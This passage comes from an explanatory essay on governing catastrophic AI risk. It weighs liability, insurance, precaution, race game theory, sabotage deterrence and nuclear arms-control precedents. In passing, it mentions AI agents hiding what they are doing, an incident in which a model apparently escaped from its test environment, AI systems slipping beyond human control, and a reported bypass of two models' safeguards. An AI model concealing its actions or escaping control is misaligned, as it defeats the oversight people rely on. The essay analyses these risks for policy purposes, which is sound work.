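If attackers used a chatbot's help to make a pathogen, the victims' families would have to show that the attackers would not have succeeded without it. That would be very hard, since even the Boston laboratory trial could not settle whether chatbots help beginners. If the attackers had run an open-weight model on their own computers, the developer would have no record of the conversation. Trout adds that developers are unlikely to be liable for many harms that arise when AI agents from different sources interact, because courts would struggle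 to determine who caused what. Slow damage, such as growing distrust, is even harder to trace.

Courts can sometimes make up for harms that never lead to a lawsuit by raising the damages in the cases that do. If only one injurer in four ends up paying, the court can multiply the award by four, as Shavell explains in a later survey, *Liability for Accidents* (2008). This doesn't work against a company that could not pay the original amount.

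Liability can cost less to administer than regulation, because lawsuits arise only after someone suffers harm, whereas a regulator has to pay its inspectors every year. Lawsuits are still expensive, and estimates that Shavell cites put the administrative cost at a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. For AI, the saving from relying on liability is probably small compared with the harm at stake, since a regulator would need to inspect only the few companies that train the most capable models.

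Liability has a further weakness under the usual rule, negligence, which makes injurers pay only if they were careless. A company that meets the standard of care pays nothing, however much of the risky activity it undertakes. Shavell mentions research and development as something courts would find hard to include in the standard. With advanced AI, the main question is often whether to build a system at all, and a court would not address that question by asking whether the developer built the system carefully.

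Liability is still worth keeping alongside regulation, because in Shavell's model the two together usually work better than either alone. The threat of lawsuits leads the more dangerous firms to take more care than the law requires, so the legal minimum can be lower. But liability adds nothing to regulation if a firm has very few assets or very little chance of being sued. Liability would probably add something for Alphabet, but not for a small startup that gives away its model weights.

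Robert Knake, a former White House cybersecurity official, would combine the two differently. In the Harvard Gazette's *Time for government, business leaders to figure out AI cybersecurity regulation* (2026), he warns that making companies pay for every harmful software error would "kill off software development". He would exempt companies that had taken certain basic steps, such as using the most secure current version of a software component, and hold the rest liable. This may suit ordinary hacking, where experts largely agree on the basic steps. It would still fail against a catastrophe, because the only penalty for skipping the steps would be a bill the company could not pay.

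### Compulsory insurance on the nuclear model

Nuclear power suggests a way to deal with companies that can't pay. Under the international conventions on nuclear liability, the operator of a plant pays for an accident even if it wasn't at fault, and victims can't sue its suppliers. In return, the law usually caps what the operator owes and requires it to carry insurance. The United States has a similar system under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator buys private insurance, and all of them contribute after a large accident. The insurance and contributions together provide about $16 billion.

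Trout proposes the same arrangement for developers of the most advanced AI, covering events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Developers would pay a definite premium now instead of facing a vague threat later, and insurers would have a reason to inspect them. American nuclear insurers send engineers into plants. The industry's own safety institute once forced out a utility's chief executive by showing the utility's board and the government regulator that the institute's warnings had gone unheeded.

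Insurance can also make companies less careful, because the insurer will pay for the harm. Shavell explains that this is not a problem if insurers can see how careful each customer is and charge accordingly. If they can't, customers usually take less care than would be best. An AI insurer would therefore need to see inside the laboratories, much as a regulator would.

The size of the harm is a greater obstacle. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, reports that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts and failures of critical infrastructure, which leaves AI catastrophes largely uninsured. He puts the surplus of all American property and casualty insurers at about $1.1 trillion, and the disaster in the example would cost about nine times that. He accepts that nobody can sell insurance against human extinction, but expects that precautions against smaller catastrophes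 would also make extinction less likely. For the risks that no insurer will take, he suggests that governments charge developers a premium, which would work like a tax on danger, paid before any disaster. Someone would still have to estimate the danger to set the premium.

Nuclear accidents have already cost more than such arrangements could cover. Japan set no cap on operators' liability, but required financial cover of only 120 billion yen per site. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima disaster has passed 10 trillion yen, which the operator could pay only with government support. Every country with nuclear power also licenses its reactors. Trout doesn't claim that insurance could fully replace AI regulation.

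### When the first error may be final

Courts and engineers learn from accidents. Flying became safe partly because investigators studied each crash and regulators changed the rules for later flights. This works only if enough people survive each error to learn from it and can still correct it. Changing the rules afterwards would be too late if the first serious error killed a large part of humanity or put an AI system permanently beyond human control.

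Some smaller errors also can't be undone. For example, nobody can recall model weights once they have left the developer's control. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) cites the legal scholar Matthew Scherer's argument that the difficulty of controlling an AI system makes it hard to limit the harm once the system exists, but doesn't make it any harder to regulate development beforehand.

A defender of trial and error could answer that small failures will come first. The Hugging Face incident was one, and developers can learn from it. If AI becomes dangerous gradually, in ways that people notice, learning from small failures may be enough. But nobody can promise that a small failure will come before a large one of the same kind, and small failures are easier to miss when an agent hides what it is doing.

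Three scholars have tried to estimate how much a society should give up to avoid such an error. Richard Posner, then a federal judge, applied ordinary cost-benefit analysis in *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). He priced human extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure. At that price, even a one-in-ten-million chance of extinction each year has an expected cost of $60 million a year. Posner was discussing a particle accelerator in New York that a few people feared might destroy the Earth, and he wanted a board to review such projects before they began. His method makes people state their assumptions, but the probability is a guess, and a guess ten times higher makes the expected cost ten times higher.

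Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor, is best known on this subject for attacking the precautionary principle, the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm without waiting for proof. He objects that regulation carries risks too, so the principle, taken strictly, would forbid both acting and not acting. But in *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) he defends a narrower version for catastrophes. He argues that regulators should take catastrophes seriously even when the probability is low or unknown, and may spend more than the expected loss to prevent them, as a household pays more for fire insurance than it expects to get back. The precaution must not cost too much or create a comparable danger. He also argues for paying to keep options open while people learn more. A developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them, so testing the model for another year first keeps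 that choice open.

The economist Martin Weitzman reached a more extreme result in a 2009 article on climate change. He asked how much consumption people should give up today to have one more unit in an uncertain future. The answer is proportional to the average value of *C*<sup>−η</sup>, where *C* is future consumption as a share of today's and η measures how much more an extra dollar is worth to someone poorer. If η is 2, a dollar becomes 100 times as valuable when consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, and 10,000 times as valuable when it falls to a hundredth. If each further tenfold fall is a tenth as likely as the one before, it adds ten times as much to the average, so the average is infinite.

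Weitzman's formal condition is what he calls a fat tail, meaning that the probability of ever larger losses, measured on a logarithmic scale, shrinks more slowly than exponentially. The average is then infinite for any positive η. He showed that fat tails arise naturally when people have to estimate how variable the future is from limited data. To avoid an infinite average, he set a minimum level of consumption, tied to the value that people place on their lives. His "dismal theorem" is that the sacrifice worth making then grows without limit as this minimum approaches zero.

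The standard criticism, which William Nordhaus made in detail, is that the result depends on an extra dollar becoming infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. People don't act as if this were true, since they accept small risks of death for modest gains. With a realistic floor on consumption, the sacrifice worth making is finite and depends heavily on the floor's level. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck added in 2015 that a society facing several possible catastrophes can't judge each one separately, and that trying to prevent them all may not be worthwhile.

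The theorem is a poor basis for an AI treaty. Nobody has shown that the losses from AI have a fat tail, and if they do, the losses from a pandemic that AI could have helped to stop might have one too. The theorem does show that when data are scarce, the right amount of precaution depends mostly on assumptions about the worst outcomes. The worked example doesn't depend on a fat tail, because its disaster has a finite cost and a developer would still decline a precaution worth ten times its price.

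### The people whom precaution harms

Regulation can also cause deaths, though it is hard to identify the victims. Opponents of strict AI rules often point to nuclear power. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.8 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, mainly by replacing coal, which pollutes the air. If safety rules stopped other plants from opening, those rules probably caused deaths. Matthew Neidell and colleagues found in 2019 that after Japan shut its reactors, higher electricity prices led households to use less heating in winter, which killed more people than the Fukushima accident itself.

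People disagree about how much regulation was to blame for the decline of nuclear power. American plants became far more expensive in the 1970s and 1980s, while safety rules multiplied and sometimes changed during construction. But Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found in 2020 that more than half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from factors outside the reactor hardware, such as engineering and supervision, and that safety rules explained only part of the later rise in the cost of containment buildings. Demand for electricity also grew more slowly than utilities had expected. South Korea regulated its reactors too, yet its costs fell, so how a country regulates evidently matters as much as whether it does.

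The US government has already taken a clumsy precaution with AI. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of a reported way to bypass their safeguards. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone for 18 days.

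Delay could also cancel the gain in the worked example. After the developer's costs, the precaution is worth $9 billion to society. If advanced AI would add 1% to the world's output of more than $110 trillion a year, each day without it costs about $3 billion. A rule that delayed AI by more than three days would then do more harm than good. If the rule cut the chance of disaster by a full percentage point instead of a tenth of one, it could justify about a month's delay. These numbers are invented, like those in the original example, but they show that a small reduction in risk can't justify a long general pause. This is a reason to apply the rules only to the few systems that might cause a catastrophe.

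### Rules that fix on the wrong thing

Early regulators also have to guess what will turn out to be dangerous. So far they have relied mainly on the amount of compute used in training. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) explains, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A 2023 order by President Biden set a reporting threshold ten times higher, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

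Compute is easy to count, but it is only a rough guide to danger. Developers have learned to improve models by letting them compute for longer when they answer, and a limit on training compute doesn't count this. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* argues that such thresholds also do little to determine who may use a model once its developer has met the requirements.

In 1980, the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem with waiting to regulate a technology. While it is new, people can change it easily but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is difficult. One way to handle this is to use thresholds only to decide which models to examine more closely. The examination can then depend on what each model can do. If the threshold is slightly wrong, a harmless model goes through some unnecessary tests. Banning it based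 on the same threshold would be a much worse mistake. The EU's approach is somewhat flexible, since the European Commission can change its threshold and can also designate models that fall below it.

### Weapons that states banned before anyone used them

States have sometimes agreed to ban a weapon before it did any harm. In 1995 they adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently, although no army was known to have used one in battle. By then China was already marketing one, and the United States was developing others. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, and no state is known to have put one there.

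The space ban has come under strain. In the 1960s the Soviet Union tested a missile that could travel most of the way around the Earth and come down before completing an orbit, which kept it just outside the ban. In 2024 American officials said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites. Russia denied it, but vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the treaty.

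These bans show that governments don't always wait for victims, but they are much weaker evidence that governments would limit something they badly want. Missiles on the ground could already reach any target that a bomb in orbit could, and armies kept the lasers they use to measure distance and guide weapons. Governments expect advanced AI to bring wealth and military power, so they would have far more to give up. Both treaties also cover objects that diplomats could describe in a sentence.

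Arms Control Today's *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) nevertheless extends the idea of early action to AI. It presents a new initiative whose organisers want governments, AI companies and security experts to shape the technology together before today's choices limit later ones. This applies Collingridge's worry to arms control. It is a good reason to start talks early, but negotiators would still have to work out what to ban.

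### Fusco's preventive layer

Regulators can act before harm occurs without licensing every model. In a paper published on 16 November 2026, Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University in Saudi Arabia argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model changes the threat before anyone commits a crime or reports an incident. He proposes a "preventive layer" in which, according to Biometric Update, a developer would notify a regulator in confidence, assess and reduce the risks, and give different users different levels of access. These duties would apply only if the model had serious cyber capabilities and people were foreseeably exposed to them. The second condition spares small developers and legitimate security researchers much of the burden that a general rule would impose.

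Fusco also wants the assessment to cover the model as people will use it, with its tools and safeguards, and wants developers to repeat it after an update or a failure. This partly answers the objection that early rules target the wrong thing, because the duties depend on what a system can do in practice and can change as the system changes. Confidential notification also gives the regulator some of the knowledge it lacks in Shavell's comparison.

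The proposal has two gaps as a defence against catastrophe. It covers cyber capabilities, so help with biological weapons would need a similar but separate rule. It may also start too late, since a duty that began at release would not have covered the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. Fusco's rule could cover such a case only if regulators treated a test environment with a way out to the internet as foreseeable exposure.

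## Why the rules would have to be international

Fusco's duties would bind only the developers that one regulator can reach. A developer in another country could release the same sort of model without notifying anyone. Advocates of international rules give three reasons for them: harm from AI crosses borders, much of the risk to everyone depends on the least careful developer, and a country that slows down alone may fall behind its rivals.

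A country needs the cooperation of others only against harms that it can't reasonably keep out on its own. The WannaCry attack of 2017, which the American and British governments blamed on North Korea, hit computers in about 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. It used a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had built and failed to keep secret, and no British law could have made the agency guard the tool better. But the hospitals could have protected themselves by installing a fix that Microsoft had published two months earlier, which many of them hadn't done. Most governments found in 2020 that they couldn't reasonably keep out a new coronavirus, and the same might be true of an AI system that had escaped human control.

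### The least careful developer

Global public goods benefit every country, whether or not it helped to provide them. In *Why cooperate?*, the economist Scott Barrett sorts these goods by whose effort decides the result. One capable country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. But goods such as the eradication of polio, which Barrett calls weakest links, depend on the country that does least, because the virus can spread again from wherever it survives.

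Safety from AI is largely a weakest-link problem. Suppose ten developers each run a 1% risk of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is almost 10%. If nine of them cut their risk to 0.1%, the total drops to about 2%, and more than half of that comes from the one that changed nothing. If that developer then hurries while the others are being careful, and its risk rises to 5%, the total climbs back to almost 6%. The nine careful developers reduce the total risk, but they can never bring it below the tenth developer's own risk.

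Developers that all mean to be careful can still disagree about what is safe, and then the least worried one goes ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) call this the unilateralist's curse in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. If five developers each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe, the chance that at least one builds it is about 23%. With twenty developers, it is about 64%.

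Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects in 37 countries aiming at artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that would match capable people at most mental tasks. Most were far too small to afford the computers a leading model needs. For now, the most dangerous project probably belongs to one of a handful of companies, most of them American or Chinese, so an agreement between those two countries would cover much of the danger.

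### Bostrom's vulnerable world

An agreement between two governments would do little if almost anyone could cause the catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explores that possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) with a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a piece of metal and a battery.

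A government might ban research in nuclear physics, but some of the physicists it dismissed would work out why, and scientists abroad would discover the reason anyway. After a few cities had been destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, raid homes and execute people on the spot for keeping them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. Very few people want to destroy a city, but he thinks it plausible that more than one in a million would try whatever the penalty. One in a million of today's population is about 8,000 people.

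Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis generalises from this case. It holds that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake, and some of the world's many people and governments will act destructively. He defines devastation as an event that kills at least 15% of humanity or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

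If individuals could easily make something as destructive as nuclear weapons, the only general protection Nick Bostrom sees is policing that can stop almost any such crime before it happens. Where states have strong reasons to act destructively, for example because whoever strikes first wins, he proposes global governance, meaning institutions that can make states cooperate. He names AI as one technology that might create this second situation. Better policing at home might not help there, and he thinks it could even make conflict between states worse.

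These remedies are themselves frightening. To illustrate the policing, Bostrom describes a world in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones, AI analyses the recordings, and officers step in when it flags something suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. Among the dangers he lists are that despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, and that a world government with a bad ideology might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He also notes that, under the hypothesis, one superpower strong enough to impose safety on everyone else would be sufficient. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way, and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

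A world police state could be as hard to undo as a catastrophe, so the argument from irreversibility also counts against building one. How far AI forces Bostrom's choice between the two depends on how many people could cause the catastrophe. As long as a leading model needs a large data centre, inspectors can watch a few companies and leave everyone else alone. But Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware. If they are right, inspecting data centres would only delay the choice.

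### The race as a game

No country gains by keeping smallpox. Once its neighbours had eliminated the disease, each country had good reason to do the same, and where a government lacked the means, others could pay. The eradication campaign still nearly failed for lack of money, although its benefits were more than 400 times its costs. By contrast, a state that keeps building AI while others hold back may gain a great deal, at least in its leaders' view. Barrett deals separately with such problems of mutual restraint, in which states have to agree on what not to do.

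*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes and criticises the argument for racing, which is that the strongest country can deter attack and protect its interests, so a country that slows down for safety checks becomes vulnerable. A simple game with invented payoffs shows when that reasoning holds. Two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or hold back, without knowing what the other will do. Higher numbers are better.

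| What the two states do | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 each | 4 each |
| One races, the other holds back | 6 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

In the first version, both states see superintelligence mainly as a prize. Racing earns a state 6 instead of 4 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Each state therefore races whatever it expects the other to do, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 4 by holding back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, researchers at the American research institute RAND, apply the name to AI in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*.

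In the second version, both states think that racing could cost them control of the system, so they value racing alone at only 3 and a race between them at 1. A state that expects the other to hold back now does better by holding back too. If it expects the other to race, it still races, because 1 is better than 0. If it thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is more than one half.

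*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) rejects the usual description of the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) found that adding risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

The kind of agreement that would work depends on what the states believe about the risk. If they believe they face the second set of payoffs, verification can be enough, because inspectors only have to convince each state that the other is more likely than not to be holding back. If they believe they face the first set, even good inspections won't stop them from racing, because each state prefers to race even when it is certain that the other is holding back. Someone would have to enforce the agreement with a penalty of more than 2, the amount a state gains by cheating.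 If inspectors catch only half the cheats, the penalty has to be more than 4.

Repetition could supply that penalty. If the states choose again every year and can see what the other did, a state that cheats gets 6 instead of 4 this year, but only 2 in every later year because the other state races too. Cheating is then a bad choice for a government that cares enough about the future. But the penalty only works if the other state has time to respond, and people who think the first superintelligence would settle the contest for good don't expect there to be time.

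Fear in one state is also not enough to prevent a race. If the other state sees only the prize, it will race, and the frightened state will race too rather than be left with nothing. Only a state that thought a two-way race was worse than being left behind would hold back without an agreement. Even leaders who fear losing control may race. Dan Hendrycks and two co-authors, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

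The payoffs that the United States and China actually see are uncertain. Rendall and colleagues find little sign that China is trying to be first to superintelligence, and they note that the United States has let Nvidia sell China some powerful chips, which would be odd in an all-out race. But they think China might feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that a race is under way. In the game, that would mean *p* had fallen below one half.

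### How safety work can raise the risk

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), shows that safety research can backfire in a race. In its model, two states learn more about a dangerous technology over time. At each step a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker and safer version, or wait. The powerful version gives it a better chance of winning but also a greater chance of causing a disaster for both. On the model's scale of harm, a disaster counts as 1 for each side and winning counts as 0. Losing falls in between, and the more hostile the two sides are, the closer it is to 1.

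In one example from Stafford and colleagues, two rival states are only mildly hostile and one is ahead. If the most powerful version of the technology carries a risk of disaster above about 20% each time a state uses it, both states can hold back, and they use a weaker version only if the state that is behind catches up. If safety research brings the risk below about 17%, both use their most powerful versions at once. With the values chosen for this example, cutting the risk per use from 21% to 16% raises the chance that the race ends in disaster from about 4% to about 17%. This assumes that the states settle on the safest course their interests allow.

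Safety work can lead rivals to use more powerful AI, much as better brakes lead drivers to go faster. Once both sides are already using the most powerful version, further safety work does reduce the danger. Safety work therefore backfires more easily between mild rivals than between bitter enemies, who would have taken the risk anyway.

Hatz reads the paper as a warning about closely matched rivals, but a close race can be either more or less dangerous. When hostility is moderate, a state that is behind tends to wait, so the danger grows if it catches up. When hostility is high and the state behind is fairly capable, it cuts corners because it can't win otherwise, so the danger shrinks if it catches up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support from human behaviour, since participants who were losing a simulated race chose unsafe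 development more often. They also responded to what their opponent had just done. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses another formal model and finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to who wins.

Rendall and colleagues hope that states could cooperate on safety research even if they can agree on nothing else. If Stafford and colleagues are right, such research would be more likely to reduce the danger when combined with limits on what states may deploy, because rivals could otherwise offset the added safety by taking more risks.

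### Rules made by one country

A single government can act without anyone else's consent. In June 2026, days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department issued an order that led the company to switch off both models for 18 days. The order's ban on foreign nationals covered even citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

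The US government had not published its order limiting foreign access to Anthropic's AI models when lawyers began to analyse it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026). Anthropic said that officials gave no details of their concern. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026), the company understood them to be worried about one safeguard, meant to stop Fable 5 from identifying software vulnerabilities. Export-control law normally governs transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes applying it to the mere use of a model as unprecedented.

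The episode is partly evidence for national rules. One government cut off two of the world's most capable models everywhere, almost at once, because an American company ran them on computers it controlled. But the same order would have had no effect on a Chinese developer, or on an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Nationality is also a poor guide to danger. If Anthropic had been able to carry out the order as written, an American criminal would have kept access and a British hospital's security team would have lost it. As reported, the order restricted only who could use the two models, so every developer could still train stronger ones, and Anthropic's competitors could keep selling their own models.

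A government with a large market can regulate some foreign companies. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to those that sell their models in Europe. But a company that dislikes the rules can keep its model out of Europe, and Europeans would still face any catastrophe the model caused from elsewhere.

### Sabotage instead of agreement

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, propose a way to restrain rivals without a treaty. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which either side could destroy the other even after being attacked. A state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would face the threat of preventive sabotage, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *Statement on the Center for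 AI Safety’s Superintelligence Strategy paper*. The sabotage could range from hacking a training run to bombing a data centre. The three also want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists and to build more AI chips in the United States.

In the first version of the game, sabotage would be a way to enforce restraint. Suppose a successful attack leaves a lone racer with a payoff of 2, the same as if both sides had raced. Racing alone is then worth less on average than the 4 from mutual restraint only if the attack succeeds more than half the time.

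Rendall and colleagues doubt that the threat would be believable. They think it is unclear whether cyberattacks would work, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. They find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop an activity that looks harmless, citing Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of RAND and the analysts Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. They do think a government might risk nuclear war if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. The threat would therefore be most believable when carrying it out was most dangerous.

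Nuclear deterrence also has a clearer trigger than a threat to sabotage a rival's AI projects. Satellites can detect a missile launch, and both sides know what it means. Nobody has defined how much AI progress counts as a bid for dominance, and a data centre looks much the same from outside whatever its owner is training. Without a treaty that let inspectors find out what was going on inside, a state planning sabotage would have to find out by spying, and a mistake could start a war.

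Supporters of MAIM could reply that mutual vulnerability sometimes leads to agreement. Hatz reports an argument by Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues that the NPT became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other. On that view, the threat of sabotage might help bring about a treaty, though each side would still need a way to check that the other was keeping it.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' AI-enabled forces, whatever course the technology takes. The United States could do this without relying on treaties or threats. The strategy would help more against a hostile army than against an engineered virus or an AI system that nobody could stop.

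## How nuclear weapons are controlled, and how well it has worked

The United States once before had to choose between relying on its own strength and seeking an agreement. In 1946 it was the only country with atomic bombs, and for a few months its official policy was to hand them over to an international body.

### The plan that failed in 1946

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large government power company. Its technical advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, assumed from the start that inspections alone would never be enough. If countries could mine uranium and run dangerous plants for peaceful reasons, inspectors would have to work out what each one intended.

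The Acheson-Lilienthal Report, finished that March, therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations that would own the world's uranium supply and carry out every activity that could lead to a bomb. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries so that no single state could seize them all if the arrangement broke down. The United States would give up its bombs in stages. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and on cooperation between the Americans and the Soviets, with no immediate punishment for violators.

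According to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal for international control of atomic energy to the United Nations, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch changed the proposal in ways that suited the United States. No country could veto action on atomic matters, and violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly an atomic attack. The first step would be a survey of Soviet uranium, before the United States had given up anything. Baruch announced the plan on 14 June 1946 as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005).

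Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, pointed out that the Soviet Union had two bargaining advantages: the Americans didn't know how much uranium it had or how far its scientists had got. He said Baruch was asking it to reveal both before the United States decided whether to go ahead. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons first and destroy them within three months, and the veto would stay. In December, ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, so the plan failed. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949. The two countries' combined stockpile grew from fewer than 20 warheads in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

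Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. Stalin had already committed to building a bomb and would not accept foreign inspectors. Many American officials valued their monopoly and expected it to last for years. Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have revealed so much about the Soviet Union that its leaders would have seen it as a threat. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have been enough. Success would have required very different circumstances, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two sides of equal strength.

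They warn that one case can't show that such plans always fail. It does show how the order of its steps can make a sensible plan unacceptable. Hatz reports a related lesson from Boudreaux and colleagues, that rivals won't regard a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China would see the same flaw in an American offer to freeze AI development while American companies were ahead.

Zaidi and Dafoe also point to one way AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons. A country that can strike back after a nuclear attack gains little from more warheads, but nobody has identified a point at which more capable AI would stop being useful.

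### The bargain that replaced it

Under later agreements, countries kept control of dangerous plants and inspectors tried to monitor them. The IAEA began with far less power than Oppenheimer's group had wanted. The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968, then greatly expanded the agency's role.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep them for now. They must not help others get them, and must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and let the IAEA check their nuclear material. In return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology. Any member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

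The NPT's inspections are as unequal as its promises. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* explains that they cover all operating nuclear facilities in members without nuclear weapons, but only the facilities the government selects in members that have them. If AI inspections followed the same rules, they would cover every country except the United States and China, where most of the danger now lies. The NPT is therefore a much better precedent for stopping a technology from spreading than for restraining the countries that already lead in it.

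### What inspectors do

IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, work rather like a bank audit. Each government declares its nuclear material and describes the plants that hold it. Plant operators record all the material that enters, leaves or stays. Inspectors then visit, count fuel assemblies, weigh and sample material, and compare the results with the records. Between visits, cameras record the sensitive areas, and seals show whether anyone has opened containers or equipment.

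Inspectors need to watch peaceful plants because the same machines can enrich uranium for reactor fuel or for bombs. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs. Enrichment removes uranium-238. Reactor fuel at 5% uranium-235 has only 19 atoms of uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235, so most of the unwanted atoms are already gone. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* puts weapons-grade uranium at 90% or more, but adds that anything from 20% up can in principle make a bomb.

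Inspectors can't account for every gram, so the IAEA decided how large a loss they should be able to detect. It calls this amount a significant quantity. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* gives the official definition: roughly the amount of material from which one can't rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive, allowing for waste along the way. The figures, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission reproduces, are:

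- 8 kg of plutonium
- 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (20% or more)
- 75 kg of uranium-235 in uranium below 20%

The IAEA also sets a detection time, the longest a loss may go unnoticed. It is about a month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is ready for use in a weapon, and about a year for less enriched uranium, which would have to be enriched further first.

Both standards have critics. The Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium, and a skilled designer could use less. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier argument that the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large, or about 1 kg of plutonium and 3 kg of uranium-235.

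Even the present figures would be hard to apply at very large plants. If a factory separated 8,000 kg of plutonium a year from used fuel and measured it to within 1%, its accounts could be wrong by 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, even if nobody had taken any. Inspectors at such plants therefore also depend on cameras, seals and frequent checks.

A larger gap came to light in 1991. Iraq had been running a secret weapons programme, some of it at a site inspectors visited regularly. The inspectors missed it because their job was to check what Iraq had declared. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which a state reports much more and lets inspectors visit more places, often at short notice. More than 140 states now have one in force. The UK government (2018), for example, agreed to tell the agency about any British uranium mines producing for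 states without nuclear weapons, and about exports of uranium too impure to use as fuel.

Countries that export nuclear equipment also restrict who can buy it. After India tested a bomb in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied, the main exporters formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its members agree on which goods to restrict and normally sell the most important ones only to states that accept IAEA inspections. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan still sold enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea through a private network.

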